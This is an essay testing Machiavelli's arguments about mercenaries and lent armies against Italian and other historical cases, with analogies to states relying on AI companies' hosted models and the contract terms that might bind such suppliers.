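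Niccolò Capponi, who wrote a book about the battle, thinks Machiavelli made this up. Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review* quotes him as saying that Machiavelli must have known the histories by Flavio Biondo and Bartolomeo Platina, both of which gave far higher casualties. Capponi calls the story a personal vendetta against professional soldiers. The reviewer points out that Capponi has an interest of his own, because one of the victorious Florentine leaders was called Neri Capponi. Still, his charge can be checked against the two earlier histories.

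Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks also include a description of the battle, which From Old Books reproduces. In it the Milanese flee, "a great slaughter of men" follows, and the victorious commander has to see to burying the dead. Leonardo was preparing to paint the battle more than 60 years after it happened, so his description is poor evidence of how many died, but it suggests that Florentines of Machiavelli's time could imagine Anghiari as bloody.

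Some modern accounts put the dead at about 900. The history blogger Beach Combing (2014) gives this figure in *The Myth of Unbloody Zagonora* and mentions "other evidence" for it, but doesn't say what the evidence is. Without a source, 900 is no more trustworthy than Machiavelli's figure of one. It is safest to conclude that his number is wrong, that he probably had reason to know it, and that the true number is uncertain.

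The battle of Zagonara, which Florence lost to Milan in 1424, is a similar case. About 20,000 men took part, and Machiavelli reports three deaths: Lodovico degli Obizi and two of his followers, who fell from their horses and drowned in mud. Beach Combing quotes an unnamed Latin author who wrote of a "miserable slaughter" of the Florentines. He also cites a letter from the time that lists Obizi, another captain and "many others" among the dead.

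Beach Combing guesses that writers recorded the deaths of officers and ignored the rest. Caferro noticed the same habit in fourteenth-century chronicles, which often name individual horsemen but call the infantry a "mass of men". Machiavelli may therefore have been careless rather than dishonest about Zagonara, taking his figure of three deaths from a source that named only the important casualties.

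Italian battles of the period were still less deadly than Crécy or Agincourt. Plate armour made a horseman hard to kill, and a live prisoner could be ransomed. Machiavelli says in *The Prince* that the mercenaries freed their prisoners without ransom, but in his account of Anghiari the victors make the captured townspeople pay. A low death toll doesn't prove soldiers were shirking, since an employer who wants to win a war may gain little from killing men who have surrendered.

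Two of his other complaints, that mercenaries avoided winter campaigns and had almost no infantry, don't fit the battle of Cascina. Mercenary armies fought it in early December 1369, and a Florentine diarist estimated his own side at 3,000 horses and 3,000 foot soldiers. Machiavelli was thinking mainly of later captains, so one battle doesn't refute him, but evidently an army could depend on hired men and still fight in winter with substantial infantry.

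### Sforza, Carmagnola, Vitelli and Hawkwood

Francesco Sforza is Machiavelli's best evidence, since he defected to Venice and then made himself duke of Milan in 1450. But he had married the last duke's daughter, which gave him a claim to the city that few captains had. Venice also changed sides, dropping him in 1449 to make peace with Milan. His career proves that a hired captain could take over a state, but not that most captains would have done so if they could.

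Carmagnola's case is more ambiguous. Machiavelli says Venice killed him out of fear, but the city was able to summon its most famous general, try him for treason and behead him on 5 May 1432, which a city at its captain's mercy could hardly have done. Venice also went on hiring captains, and one of them, Roberto da San Severino, died fighting for it in 1487, although Machiavelli later wrote that no wage was enough to make mercenaries die for an employer.

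Machiavelli's argument about Paolo Vitelli depends on a victory Vitelli never won. He failed to take Pisa in 1499, and the Florentines, who suspected him of treachery, arrested and beheaded him. Machiavelli leaves this out. He could reply that Vitelli was easy to arrest because he hadn't won, but he would then be using a captain's failure as evidence that captains are too powerful.

Sir John Hawkwood, an English knight, fought in France before bringing his company to Italy, according to a note in Project Gutenberg's edition of *The Prince*. Machiavelli grants that Hawkwood never turned on Florence but says that "since he did not conquer his fidelity cannot be proved".

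Caferro's account contains a fairly good test of Machiavelli's verdict. In 1364 Hawkwood led Pisa's army to the walls of Florence, and Florence saved itself by bribing the English company and a German band that fought alongside it. Most of his comrades behaved as Machiavelli would have expected, but Hawkwood was one of the few who refused the money and stayed with Pisa. He also went on to win a major battle, beating Florence at Cascina on behalf of Milan. Then, to everyone's surprise, he withdrew from Tuscany, looting the country around Pisa on the way. Florence kept him on a permanent retainer from 1378, and he died there in 1394.

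It is hard to think of a captain whose career Machiavelli would have accepted as evidence against his verdict. He could take a captain's defeat as proof that hired arms are useless, and a victory followed by betrayal as proof that they are dangerous. When a captain won and stayed loyal, Machiavelli put it down to luck, arguing that Florence was safe from the elder Sforza because a rival captain, Braccio, kept him in check. If a captain never won, nobody could tell whether he would have stayed loyal after a victory.

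Machiavelli's argument makes better sense as a warning about risk. An able captain could ruin the city that hired him, so the city shouldn't depend on his loyalty. Loyal captains don't refute that, just as years without a fire don't show that insurance was a waste of money. But to show that mercenaries were a worse risk than the alternatives, Machiavelli would have had to establish how often captains betrayed their employers, which means counting the loyal ones too.

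People who judge AI suppliers could make the same mistake. No company is clearly known to have withdrawn its AI from a client in wartime. This doesn't prove that none ever will, but it should count as some evidence against it, and as stronger evidence after each war in which no company withdraws.

### Why rulers hired them anyway

Leeson and Piano accept nearly all of Machiavelli's complaints. They ask why Italian rulers, who knew the complaints too, went on hiring mercenaries for two centuries. They argue that rulers feared their own citizens more. Armed citizens cared who governed the city and might overthrow the government. Foreign mercenaries might rob the countryside or desert, but they knew little about local politics, sometimes didn't speak the language, and had no interest in ruling.

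They put this into a small model, in which a ruler chooses the share *c* of his army that consists of citizens. A share *g* of the citizens supports him, and the rest will try to depose him if they are in the army. An army made up only of mercenaries would cost him a share *v* of his wealth *w*. On average he can expect to keep

[1 − *c*(1 − *g*)] × *w*[1 − *v*(1 − *c*)].

The first bracket is his chance of staying in power, and the rest is the wealth that the mercenaries leave him. More citizens in the army make the first part smaller and the second part larger. The best share of citizens is

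*c* = [2*v* − 1 + *g*(1 − *v*)] / [2*v*(1 − *g*)],

or none if this comes out below zero, and all if it comes out above one. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an all-mercenary army would cost the ruler 40 per cent of his wealth.

| Citizens who support the ruler | Best share of citizens in his army |
|---|---|
| A third or fewer | None |
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 50 per cent |
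| About 71 per cent or more | All |

With 60 per cent support and a half-citizen army, the ruler has an 80 per cent chance of keeping 80 per cent of his wealth, so he keeps 64 per cent on average. An army of only citizens or only mercenaries would leave him with an average of 60 per cent.

Leeson and Piano test the idea on Venice and Florence, which were similar in size, wealth and institutions around 1200. Venice stayed politically calm and mostly used its own citizens as soldiers, raising 3,300 of them for a war against Verona in the 1320s. Its four notable uses of mercenaries before the late fourteenth century, in 1299, 1311, 1362 and 1369, all coincided with unrest or came soon after it. Florence changed regime in 1250, 1260, 1266, 1267 and 1282, and came to rely on hired men. The kind of mercenary Florence hired also fits the idea. The popular government of the 1250s, whose enemies were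 nobles who fought on horseback, hired cavalry. The faction that ruled in 1302 could trust the nobles but not the ordinary citizens, and it hired infantry.

Leeson and Piano's evidence comes from only two cities, and they admit that it can't establish the cause. Some of it is also questionable. Venice sent mercenaries to put down revolts in Crete and Trieste in 1362 and 1369, which is different from a government fearing its own army at home. Leeson and Piano also date Florence's heavy use of mercenaries from 1250. But Caferro reports that in 1260 the city fielded nearly 1,400 horsemen of its own and only 200 hired ones, and in the army of 1302 only about one man in seven was a non-Florentine infantryman. By 1341 the cavalry was almost entirely mercenary, with 2,000 hired horsemen and no more than 40 citizens.

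Caferro's narrative suggests a simpler explanation, that Florence copied the armies that beat it. Siena defeated it in 1260 with the help of German horsemen, and Florence then began to recruit mercenaries systematically. The lord of Lucca, who also had German cavalry, defeated it in 1325, and Florence then began hiring Germans in large numbers. Leeson and Piano object that a city could have trained its own citizens within 20 years, but that assumes Florentine merchants would have agreed to become full-time cavalrymen.

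The model also leaves out the possibility that a mercenary will take power himself, as Francesco Sforza did. Even so, fear of armed citizens was surely one reason rulers hired mercenaries, because Florence banned its people from owning swords in 1280. If Leeson and Piano are right, mercenaries could be useful to a ruler but bad for his city. A government today might likewise prefer company AI to soldiers, whatever the AI's military value, because software has no stake in who governs.

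### The condottiere who argues against condottieri

In *The Art of War*, Machiavelli has Fabrizio Colonna make the case against mercenaries. Colonna was a real condottiere from a family of condottieri, and he held none of the opinions he defends in the book. His service to Spain had helped bring the Medici back to Florence in 1512, and Machiavelli lost his job as a result.

The other speakers notice the contradiction. Cosimo Rucellai, the host, asks why Fabrizio has never used the ancient methods he recommends, and Fabrizio says that he has never had the opportunity. Cosimo then raises the better objection that modern soldiers draw a salary even in peacetime, so they don't need to rob anyone. Fabrizio replies that there isn't enough peacetime work for them and that paying them is a corrupt practice. Soon afterwards he claims never to have been a professional soldier.

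Marcia Colish offers a literary and a political explanation for this odd choice of spokesman. The literary one is that Italian writers of the previous century liked to give an argument to somebody known to believe the opposite. Poggio Bracciolini, for example, had a man with a reputation for greed attack greed. When a puzzled reader wrote to Poggio about it, he answered that the irony was entertaining and that people should judge an argument apart from whoever makes it. The political explanation is that the Colonna were old rivals of the Orsini, a family that had married into the Medici, so praising a Colonna was a discreet way of insulting Florence's rulers.

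If Colish is right, Fabrizio's speeches are not an insider's confession, and they add nothing to the evidence against mercenaries. Cosimo's objection about peacetime salaries is more interesting because it shows that Machiavelli understood the best answer to his own complaint, yet he gave Fabrizio, his spokesman, no good reply to it.

### Contract terms that kept captains loyal

In its military code of 1337, Florence tried to control the men it hired. Foreign soldiers had to provide a guarantor against fraud. A cavalry captain needed a horse worth 50 florins. Two days after payday, officials mustered the men, checked each one and his equipment against a list, and docked his wages as a fine for anything missing. Contracts elsewhere in Italy also required captains to tell their employer before accepting another offer, and barred them from working for the employer's enemies.

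The size of each unit mattered as well. After its defeat at Cascina, Florence hired three German captains with 170 or more lances each (a lance was a knight, a squire and a page). For its next war it went back to mostly small contingents, because it feared what would happen if a big one deserted.

Venice began to rely on generosity toward its mercenaries once its wars needed more soldiers than its citizens could supply. From the late fourteenth century it lengthened contracts from a few months to a few years and renewed them almost automatically. It gave captains land and pensions that also covered their families, and it made some of them citizens or even nobles. Mallett wrote that the Venetians "domesticated" their condottieri in this way.

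Nobody seems to have proposed holding AI suppliers by terms like these, but most of them have a plausible equivalent.

| Term | What it gave the city | Possible equivalent for an AI supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Short contracts, often renewed | A regular chance to drop a bad captain | Short contracts, with a replacement ready |
| Musters and fines | Proof that it got the men and horses it paid for | Tests of every new version, and deductions for failures |
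| A guarantor | Somebody else to hold responsible for fraud | A financial bond, or a copy of the weights left with a third party |
| Notice of other offers | Time to make a better offer or find another captain | A long notice period before the supplier can withdraw |
| Small units | Limited damage from one desertion | Several suppliers |
| Land, pensions and citizenship | A captain with something to lose | Long contracts, and valuable property in the client state |

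A short contract is useful only if the client can find a replacement before it ends. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work off Claude, which is longer than a Florentine contract. Until changing models becomes quicker, a long notice period would probably protect a client better than frequent renewals.

AI is easier to inspect than mercenaries in one way and harder in another. A muster officer could count horses but couldn't stage a battle to test how the men would behave, whereas a tester can put a model through thousands of simulated emergencies in an afternoon. Unlike the horses, though, a hosted model can be changed after inspection without the client noticing, so the tests would have to cover every version before it goes into use.

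Leeson and Piano are sceptical that Italian cities could enforce anything beyond the musters, because a city whose army consisted of mercenaries had nobody to send against them. An AI company has no army and has to obey American courts, so fines and guarantees should work better for the United States than they did for Florence.

Contract penalties would do less for an American ally. No penalty clause would have kept Anthropic's models running after the US government's order of June 2026. To have something to seize, as Venice could seize a captain's estates, an ally could instead require the supplier to keep machines, staff and a copy of the weights on the ally's territory. The company's managers would still have to weigh losing a data centre abroad against prosecution at home, and most would probably give up the data centre.

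## What lent armies did to the states that called them in

An American ally that uses an American company's hosted model ultimately depends on Washington, and Machiavelli's warning about lent armies concerns that kind of dependence. He gave six examples, two from ancient Italy, one from the Byzantine Empire and three from the wars of his own lifetime. In three of them, the troops or their ruler turned on the host. The other three hosts had an anxious time but kept their cities.

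Machiavelli tells most of these stories in a sentence or two and leaves out details that change several of them. Those details also matter for calling company AI an auxiliary force, a label that fits awkwardly because the client state pays for the AI.

### Capua and Rhegium

Capua, a rich city south of Rome, asked the Romans in 343 BC for help against the Samnites, a people from the nearby hills. Rome beat the Samnites and left two legions as a garrison. According to the *Discourses* chapter *Of the dangers incurred by princes or republics*, the men were "rotting in idleness" when they decided the Capuans didn't deserve a city they couldn't defend. They planned to seize it, but Rome found out in time.

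In his chapter on conspiracies, Machiavelli explains how Rome dealt with the plot. A consul went to Capua and let the soldiers believe they would keep their quarters there. They thought they had plenty of time and did nothing until they noticed he was splitting them up.

Machiavelli writes in the chapter on auxiliaries that Rome "at once met and defeated" the plot. But in Livy, his source, some of the men whom the consul had sent away gathered others, forced a retired commander to lead them and marched towards Rome. The general who met them negotiated, and the mutineers got an amnesty and better conditions of service. Livy warns that his own sources agreed on almost nothing except that there had been a mutiny. The plot did more harm to Rome, which had lent the soldiers, than to Capua, which kept its city.

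Machiavelli also describes Rome and Capua as partners in a "league and treaty". In Livy's account, however, Rome at first refused to help the Capuans because it had a treaty with the Samnites, so they surrendered their city and lands to Rome so that Rome would be defending its own territory. If Livy is right, Capua had given up its independence before the garrison arrived.

Rhegium, now Reggio Calabria, asked Rome for a garrison in about 280 BC, when King Pyrrhus of Epirus was invading Italy. The Greek historian Polybius puts the force at 4,000 men under an officer called Decius. The soldiers killed or drove out the citizens and took the city for themselves. Machiavelli reports that the people lost their city and their lives. He leaves out that Rome besieged its own garrison about ten years later, executed the 300 or so men it captured alive, and gave the city back to the surviving inhabitants.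 Polybius thought the Romans did this to recover their allies' trust.

Rome's concern for its reputation therefore gave its allies some protection, but it came too late to save most of the people of Rhegium. The case also gives little support to Machiavelli's ranking, because hired troops had already done the same thing to a neighbouring city. Polybius says the garrison was copying the Mamertines, a band of mercenaries who had seized Messana, just across the strait, a few years earlier.

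The soldiers in Capua and Rhegium did not act on Rome's orders, so we can learn little from either case about a supplier or its government. The cases would matter for company AI mainly if AI agents stopped following their maker's instructions.

### The Ottomans at Gallipoli

In Machiavelli's third example of betrayal in *The Prince*, the emperor of Constantinople brought ten thousand Turks into Greece "to oppose his neighbours", and they refused to leave when the war was over. The emperor was John VI Kantakouzenos, and his main enemies were fellow Byzantines. From 1341 he fought for control of the empire against the supporters of a child emperor, John V Palaiologos. Both sides called in Turkish troops from Anatolia. In 1346 Kantakouzenos married his daughter to Orhan, the Ottoman ruler, and the following year he took Constantinople.

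Fighting between the two emperors resumed in 1352. Orhan's son Suleyman led a cavalry army into Thrace for Kantakouzenos and defeated John V's Serbian and Bulgarian allies. His men also occupied Tzympe, a small fortress near Gallipoli, and stayed there. In March 1354 an earthquake brought down the walls of Gallipoli. Most of the inhabitants fled, and Suleyman moved in. Kantakouzenos offered money for the town's return, but Orhan kept putting him off. Kantakouzenos lost his throne before the end of the year, and the Ottomans had a port from which to conquer the Balkans.

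The Turks lived largely on plunder, but Kantakouzenos seems to have paid them as well. Nikephoros Gregoras, a historian who had once been his friend, complained that Kantakouzenos spent money on them that a Russian prince had sent to repair Hagia Sophia. Suleyman commanded them and answered to his father.

Gallipoli is Machiavelli's strongest evidence. The lent army was effective, it obeyed another ruler, and its success put it where it could do the most damage. Machiavelli says that with auxiliaries "the ruin is ready made", but this ruin took more than ten years. Turkish troops had crossed into Europe, fought, looted and gone home several times before 1352, so Kantakouzenos had some reason to expect them to leave again. Any state that judges a lender by its past conduct could make the same mistake. Kantakouzenos probably should have given less weight to that record and more to Tzympe, which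 gave the Ottomans a permanent base on his side of the straits.

The town's later history supports Machiavelli's argument less well. In 1366 Count Amadeus of Savoy, a cousin of John V, brought an army from Italy, took Gallipoli from the Ottomans, handed it over to the Byzantines and went home. Ten years later another claimant to the Byzantine throne gave it back to the Ottomans in return for their help in another civil war. The empire lost Gallipoli for good because its own rulers were willing to trade territory for soldiers.

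### The French and Swiss at Pisa

Florence had lost Pisa in 1494 and wanted it back. In 1500 Louis XII of France, who had recently conquered Milan, lent the Florentines an army. Machiavelli says that by using it they "ran more danger than at any other time of their troubles". Liberty Fund's *Niccolo Machiavelli (1469-1527)* notes that he served several times as a commissary, a civilian official with the army besieging Pisa, and that Florence sent him on an important mission in July 1500. He went to the French court, where he had to explain what had gone wrong.

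*A history of the commonwealth of Florence* describes the "mutinous and scandalous conduct" of the troops outside Pisa. The army then broke up, but no part of it tried to take Florence. Its infantry was mostly Swiss, and some of the Swiss, claiming that Florence owed them money, seized the Florentine commissary and made him pay for his release.

Machiavelli tells another part of the story in the *Discourses*, as an example of indecision. The Pisans offered to surrender to the French commander, Beaumont, if he promised not to hand their city to Florence within four months. The Florentines refused because they didn't trust the French king, and the siege then failed. Machiavelli thought they should have accepted. Once the French were inside Pisa, the king would either have handed it over or shown that he never meant to. While they remained outside, he could keep making promises at Florence's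 expense.

This advice is surprising because Machiavelli thought a state should try almost anything before relying on auxiliaries. He evidently believed that Florence gained nothing by only half trusting an army it had already borrowed.

Louis and Florence both paid for the army. In the same chapter, Machiavelli says that Florence had promised Louis 50,000 ducats once it had Pisa back. Francesco Guicciardini, a younger Florentine historian, adds that the king paid for the heavy cavalry and Florence for 5,000 Swiss. The Florentines had also asked for Beaumont, whom they trusted because he had once returned the port of Livorno. They paid for much of the army and had some say in who led it, but Beaumont remained the king's officer.

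The Swiss at Pisa were Louis's mercenaries, lent to Florence as auxiliaries. They failed Florence as mercenaries fail, by quarrelling about pay and leaving. A state that borrows another's hired soldiers also takes on the faults of hired soldiers. Similarly, if an ally supplied its partners with AI bought from a company, the partners would face both the company's commercial interests and the ally's politics.

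### The pope's Spaniards at Ravenna

Machiavelli's leading example in his chapter on auxiliaries is Julius II, who "threw himself entirely into the hands of the foreigner" by borrowing King Ferdinand of Spain's troops to take Ferrara. The French routed those troops at Ravenna on 11 April 1512. Then, to everyone's surprise, the Swiss drove the French out of Italy. Machiavelli concludes that only luck kept Julius from becoming the prisoner of his enemies or his helpers.

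Julius, Ferdinand and Venice formed the Holy League by a treaty of 4 October 1511. British History Online's *Spain* reproduces an English summary. Ferdinand promised to send Ramon de Cardona, his viceroy of Naples, with 10,000 foot soldiers, 1,200 heavy cavalry, 1,000 light cavalry and artillery. The pope was to add 600 heavy cavalry. Cardona would command the allies' combined army, review the papal troops and see that they were properly armed. As far as command goes, then, Machiavelli was right that Julius had put himself in foreign hands.

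The hosts paid for most of it, however. According to a Venetian summary of the treaty, also on British History Online, the pope and the government of Venice owed Cardona 80,000 gold ducats for the first two months, due on the day they published the treaty, and 40,000 a month afterwards. Spread over 12,200 men, 40,000 ducats comes to a little more than 3 each, which was roughly a foot soldier's monthly wage. Cavalry cost more, so Ferdinand probably still had to pay some of the cost himself.

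The pope and Venice also had to give security for their payments in Naples or Sicily, both of which Ferdinand ruled. In return, a papal commissary could inspect the Spanish troops every month, and no ally was to make peace without the others.

Machiavelli's version of the outcome is too gloomy. The treaty's stated aim was to recover Bologna, which the French had captured in May 1511, and Cardona's army was besieging it early in 1512, according to History of War's *War of the Holy League, 1510-1514*. The siege failed, but Julius had the city by July, when he announced in a papal bull that he had reconquered it with his allies' help and that the duke of Ferrara had begged him for pardon. The popes held Bologna until Napoleon's invasion nearly three centuries later, although Machiavelli writes in the *Discourses* that a ruler who borrows an army to attack others is after something "he can never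 hold".

It is hard to say whether the Spaniards deserved any credit for this. Ferdinand claimed that the battle of Ravenna had exhausted the French king's resources. His own troops had lost the battle, so he had a motive to say so, but the claim has some support. The French lost their general, Gaston de Foix, at Ravenna, and *War of the League of Cambrai* dates their expulsion from Milan to May, only a month later. Even in Machiavelli's version, the Swiss who saved Julius from depending on the Spaniards were foreign troops too.

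The Spaniards went on to overthrow the government of Florence, rather than that of their host, Julius II. In August 1512 Cardona marched into Tuscany, sacked the town of Prato and brought the Medici back to Florence. Julius had wanted the Medici restored. The University of Pennsylvania's *Political Transitions* lists an agreement between the papacy and the Habsburgs to restore them in return for support. Perrens, in *Histoire de Florence*, dates the payment of the Spanish troops at Florence to 12 September, two days before Cardinal Giovanni de' Medici entered the city. Machiavelli leaves the episode out of his chapter on auxiliaries, although he lost his post because of it. It would have supported a different point, that a lent army can be most dangerous to the host's neighbours.

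### Paying for troops that someone else commands

The table adds one case that Machiavelli doesn't use, an English army that landed in Spain in 1512.

| Lent army | Who paid | Who commanded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capua, 343–342 BC | Rome | Roman officers | The troops plotted to seize the city, and Rome stopped them |
| Rhegium, about 280 BC | Rome, presumably | Decius, in Roman service | The troops seized the city, and Rome returned it about ten years later |
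| Thrace, 1352–1354 | Kantakouzenos in part, and plunder | Suleyman, for Orhan | The Ottomans kept Gallipoli |
| Pisa, 1500 | Florence for the Swiss, Louis XII for the cavalry | Beaumont, for Louis XII | The troops mutinied and the army broke up |
| Ravenna, 1512 | Mostly the pope and Venice | Cardona, for Ferdinand | The army lost the battle and later invaded Tuscany |
| Northern Spain, 1512 | England | The Marquis of Dorset, for Henry VIII | The army went home without invading France |

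In the *Discourses*, auxiliaries are by definition paid by the lender, so the forces at Pisa and Ravenna shouldn't count as auxiliaries, or at least not fully. Yet Machiavelli's first example of auxiliaries is Julius's Spaniards at Ravenna, and his second is the army Florence borrowed for Pisa.

Machiavelli almost certainly knew who paid at Pisa, since he worked for the government that was finding the money. Perhaps he had Capua in mind when he wrote the stricter definition and didn't check it against the other cases. More probably he cared less about pay than about command, and Julius had no more authority over Cardona's army than Capua had over the legions stationed there.

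This greatly weakens the objection that company AI can't be an auxiliary because the client pays for it. The pope paid Cardona, who passed the money on to his soldiers but took his orders from Ferdinand. A defence ministry's payments likewise don't change which government its supplier has to obey. Anyone who keeps the strict definition could call host-paid troops a separate kind, but the practical danger would be the same.

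Paying did help, though. Julius got monthly inspections and a promise about the peace, neither of which Capua seems to have had from Rome. A paying client can ask an AI supplier for similar things, such as the right to test each version of a model. A client in a payment dispute with its supplier is also better off than Florence was, because it may lose the model but doesn't have several thousand angry Swiss soldiers on its territory.

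### The English army that went home

In November 1511 Ferdinand and his son-in-law Henry VIII of England agreed to attack south-western France together. England would send 6,000 men to conquer Aquitaine, which it claimed, and Spain would send an army to help. Each king would pay his own troops. Henry could not recall his army without Ferdinand's consent, and neither king could make a truce with France unless the other agreed.

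In March 1512 Ferdinand and Henry made both armies bigger. Ferdinand was to provide 3,000 more horsemen and Henry was to pay for half of them, although they would serve in Ferdinand's army. Paying for troops under another ruler's command was evidently quite normal at the time.

The English who landed in northern Spain had all three marks of auxiliaries, since their pay, officers and flag were English. They had also come to conquer land for their own king, so Ferdinand was not a host in quite the way Capua was. Ferdinand described what followed in a letter to his envoys, which appears in the 1512 part of British History Online's *Spain*. He wanted the two armies to enter France through Pamplona, but the English commander, the Marquis of Dorset, insisted on going straight to Bayonne to besiege it. They argued for most of the summer. In September Dorset agreed to march, but then announced that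 his men would stay in the field for only 25 more days.

Ferdinand asked Dorset to reconsider, without success. The English threatened to go home overland through France if Ferdinand didn't find them ships. Ferdinand provided them, reasoning that keeping an unwilling army would do no good and might have "disagreeable consequences". According to the letter, Dorset's second-in-command and many of his officers preferred Ferdinand's plan, but the decision was Dorset's.

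Ferdinand also left out that Pamplona was the capital of Navarre, a small kingdom he was conquering that same summer. An English army near Bayonne helped keep the French busy, and Dorset understandably suspected that he was fighting to win Navarre instead of Aquitaine. Ferdinand had promised not to make a truce with France without Henry's agreement, but he then signed one for six months in both kings' names, so if anyone was betrayed, it was Henry, who had lent the army.

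The ban on recalling the English army was also of little use. Its commander decided to leave without an order from Henry, and Ferdinand had no practical way to stop him. A client state whose contract forbids a supplier to withdraw a hosted model is in a similar position if the supplier, or the supplier's government, breaks that promise during a war. The state might win damages afterwards. Ferdinand's remedy the following year was to offer to conquer Aquitaine with Spanish troops alone, provided that Henry paid half the cost and sent another army into Normandy.

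### Limits on what a borrower could attack

Cesare Borgia is the last of Machiavelli's six hosts. His French troops took two towns for him and did him no harm. But he had reason to think them unreliable, because early in 1500 Louis needed his soldiers back to deal with a revolt in Milan, and Borgia's campaign stopped.

Louis continued to restrict Borgia even after Borgia had turned to mercenaries. *A history of the commonwealth of Florence* records that Louis ordered him to stop harassing Florence, repeated the order when he resumed, and made him give back Arezzo, a Florentine town that had rebelled with his encouragement. Borgia obeyed because he needed French goodwill.

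Borgia's case is the most like a supplier's usage policy or a foreign government's conditions on access to a model. Louis wanted to decide which of the Romagna's neighbours Borgia might attack, and he could do this without a mutiny or an invasion. He didn't want the Romagna for himself. The restriction was very welcome to Florence. Whether such limits are a danger depends on whether one is the borrower or the borrower's next target. Machiavelli worked for Florence, the target in this case, but wrote about the limits mainly from the borrower's side.

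### One success for hundreds of betrayals

In Thomson's translation, Machiavelli says that "for one who has succeeded with such assistance, hundreds have been betrayed". Where Thomson has "hundreds", the Italian has *infiniti*, meaning countless people, and his "betrayed" is *ingannati*, which is closer to "deceived" or "disappointed". Florence was certainly disappointed at Pisa, and Ferdinand by the English. The looser reading makes the claim much easier to defend but less alarming, since many people are also disappointed by armies they hire or raise themselves.

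Even Machiavelli's cases don't come near a ratio of hundreds to one. Of his six hosts, Rhegium and Kantakouzenos lost cities to the troops they had called in, and Capua nearly did. The auxiliaries of Julius, Florence and Borgia did not betray them, and two of those three hosts got at least part of what they wanted.

Nobody seems to have systematically counted what lent armies did to the states that called them in, but examples of ones that won and left are easy to find. Amadeus of Savoy's army did so at Gallipoli. Machiavelli described how Borgia sent away most of the French cavalry he had borrowed, so as not to alarm his rebellious captains, before he trapped and killed them at Senigallia at the end of 1502. In the 1780s a French army under the Comte de Rochambeau helped the Americans defeat the British at Yorktown. France paid the army and supplied its officers, and it went home afterwards.

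A lent army can also harm its host by going home. In 1367 Edward, the Black Prince, led an English army into Castile and put King Pedro back on his throne. Pedro had promised to cover the cost and didn't. The army had not failed in battle or betrayed Pedro, but it was unpaid and sick, and it withdrew. Two years later, when Pedro no longer had its support, his half-brother defeated and killed him.

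These examples, like Machiavelli's, are not a fair sample. People remember a garrison that murders its hosts, but one that spends the winter in barracks and then leaves may go unrecorded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 states borrow armies and 10 of them are betrayed. If historians record all 10 betrayals but only one in nine of the other 90 cases, a reader will find 20 cases, half of them betrayals. A 10 per cent risk will look like a 50 per cent risk, which happens to be the proportion in Machiavelli's list if Capua counts.

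States that borrow armies are usually in trouble already. Capua was losing to the Samnites, and Kantakouzenos was in the middle of a civil war. Some of what happened to such hosts would have happened without the auxiliaries. Machiavelli thought that even harsh terms from the enemy would be easier to bear than a lent army. That was probably true for Rhegium, but probably not for Capua, which ended up with its city intact and the Samnites gone.

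The lender's interests seem to explain what happened better than borrowing alone. Orhan ruled the opposite shore and wanted land in Europe, and his host was too divided to throw him out. Louis XVI, who sent Rochambeau, wanted to weaken Britain and had given up any claim to the territory of the new United States. A state that buys AI from a company in an allied country is usually closer to the American position than to the Byzantine one, because the ally doesn't want its territory, so a takeover is unlikely. The state is much less protected against what happened to Pedro and Borgia, whose lenders had other uses for their armies or different ideas about how to use them.

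## How Florence's own militia fared from 1506 to 1512

The French army that Florence borrowed in 1500 broke up outside Pisa. In September 1505 Florence's guns breached Pisa's walls, but its mercenary infantry refused to go through the gap. That winter Machiavelli went into the Tuscan countryside to recruit farmers instead. For the next six years he helped to run a militia of the kind he later recommended in *The Prince*, so its record is some of the best evidence about his advice. The militia helped to recover Pisa in 1509 but collapsed at Prato in 1512.

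### Cesare Borgia's three armies

Machiavelli had already watched a ruler replace other people's soldiers with his own. Florence sent him as an envoy to Cesare Borgia in October 1502, just as Borgia's hired captains rebelled, and he stayed until the following January. By then Borgia had moved from French auxiliaries to mercenaries. Colish recounts that Machiavelli told one of the captains, Paolo Orsini, who had once worked for Florence, that he was now a poor servant of the city, and that Orsini answered rudely. Borgia had Orsini strangled in January 1503.

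To replace these captains, Borgia called up men from the Romagna, one from each household. In *The Prince* Machiavelli admiringly calls him "complete master of his own forces".

*The Prince* presents the three stages as tidier than they were. Borgia used hired captains and French cavalry side by side for much of the time, and Spanish professionals served among his own men. His own troops also could not save him after his father, Pope Alexander VI, died in August 1503. Borgia lost the money and protection that came with the papacy, and most of his state fell apart within a few months. Machiavelli points out that the Romagna waited for him for more than a month, which suggests his subjects were fairly loyal, but they were not strong enough to keep him in power.

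Florentines had also been discussing a militia for some time. The art historian Pastore mentions Domenico Cecchi, a reformer of the 1490s, and Antonio Giacomini, an army commissioner who complained that the captains hired against Pisa were insolent and undisciplined. He also thinks a battle scene that the republic commissioned from Michelangelo in 1504 was propaganda for the militia. It showed Florentine soldiers scrambling out of the Arno to arm themselves after a false alarm, the day before they beat Pisa in 1364. He may be right, but the militia law came two years after the commission, and the army of 1364 included many mercenaries.

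### How the militia became law

Machiavelli argued for the militia in *La cagione dell'ordinanza* ("The reason for the militia"). A misplaced subtitle dated this paper to 1512, after the republic had fallen, but *Pareceres sobre o ordenamento militar (Giribizi d'ordinanza), de Maquiavel* (2016) dates it to 1506, so he wrote it before he knew how the militia would fare. The encyclopedia article *Armi* says he argued from a principle he said everyone knew, that a state needs both justice and arms. He told the Florentines they had little justice and no arms at all.

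Machiavelli and Piero Soderini, the head of the government, began recruiting before a law authorised the militia, hoping that sceptics would come round once they saw the soldiers. In February 1506 about 400 countrymen paraded in Florence's main square in red and white, with breastplates and lances. The apothecary Luca Landucci wrote in his diary that people thought nobody had ever arranged anything finer for the city.

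The militia's supporters were just as careful about what they wrote. According to *Perché non si usa allegare i Romani* (2002), they hardly ever mentioned their real model, the army of the Roman republic, because opinion in Florence was extremely hostile to it. Machiavelli and his collaborators instead presented the militia as a practical scheme that the city could adopt step by step.

The Great Council, the assembly of citizens entitled to hold office, passed the law on 6 December 1506 by 841 votes to 317. The law created a magistracy called the Nine to enrol, arm and train the men in peacetime. In wartime, command passed to the Ten, the committee that already ran Florence's wars. Machiavelli became the Nine's secretary the following month, in addition to his other duties.

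### Who served, and who was afraid of them

The recruits came mainly from the *contado*, the countryside that Florence ruled directly. They were subjects of the republic, not citizens, and had no vote in the Great Council. Machiavelli includes subjects in his definition of own arms, so the militia qualifies, but the theory that armed citizens keep a republic free hardly applies to it.

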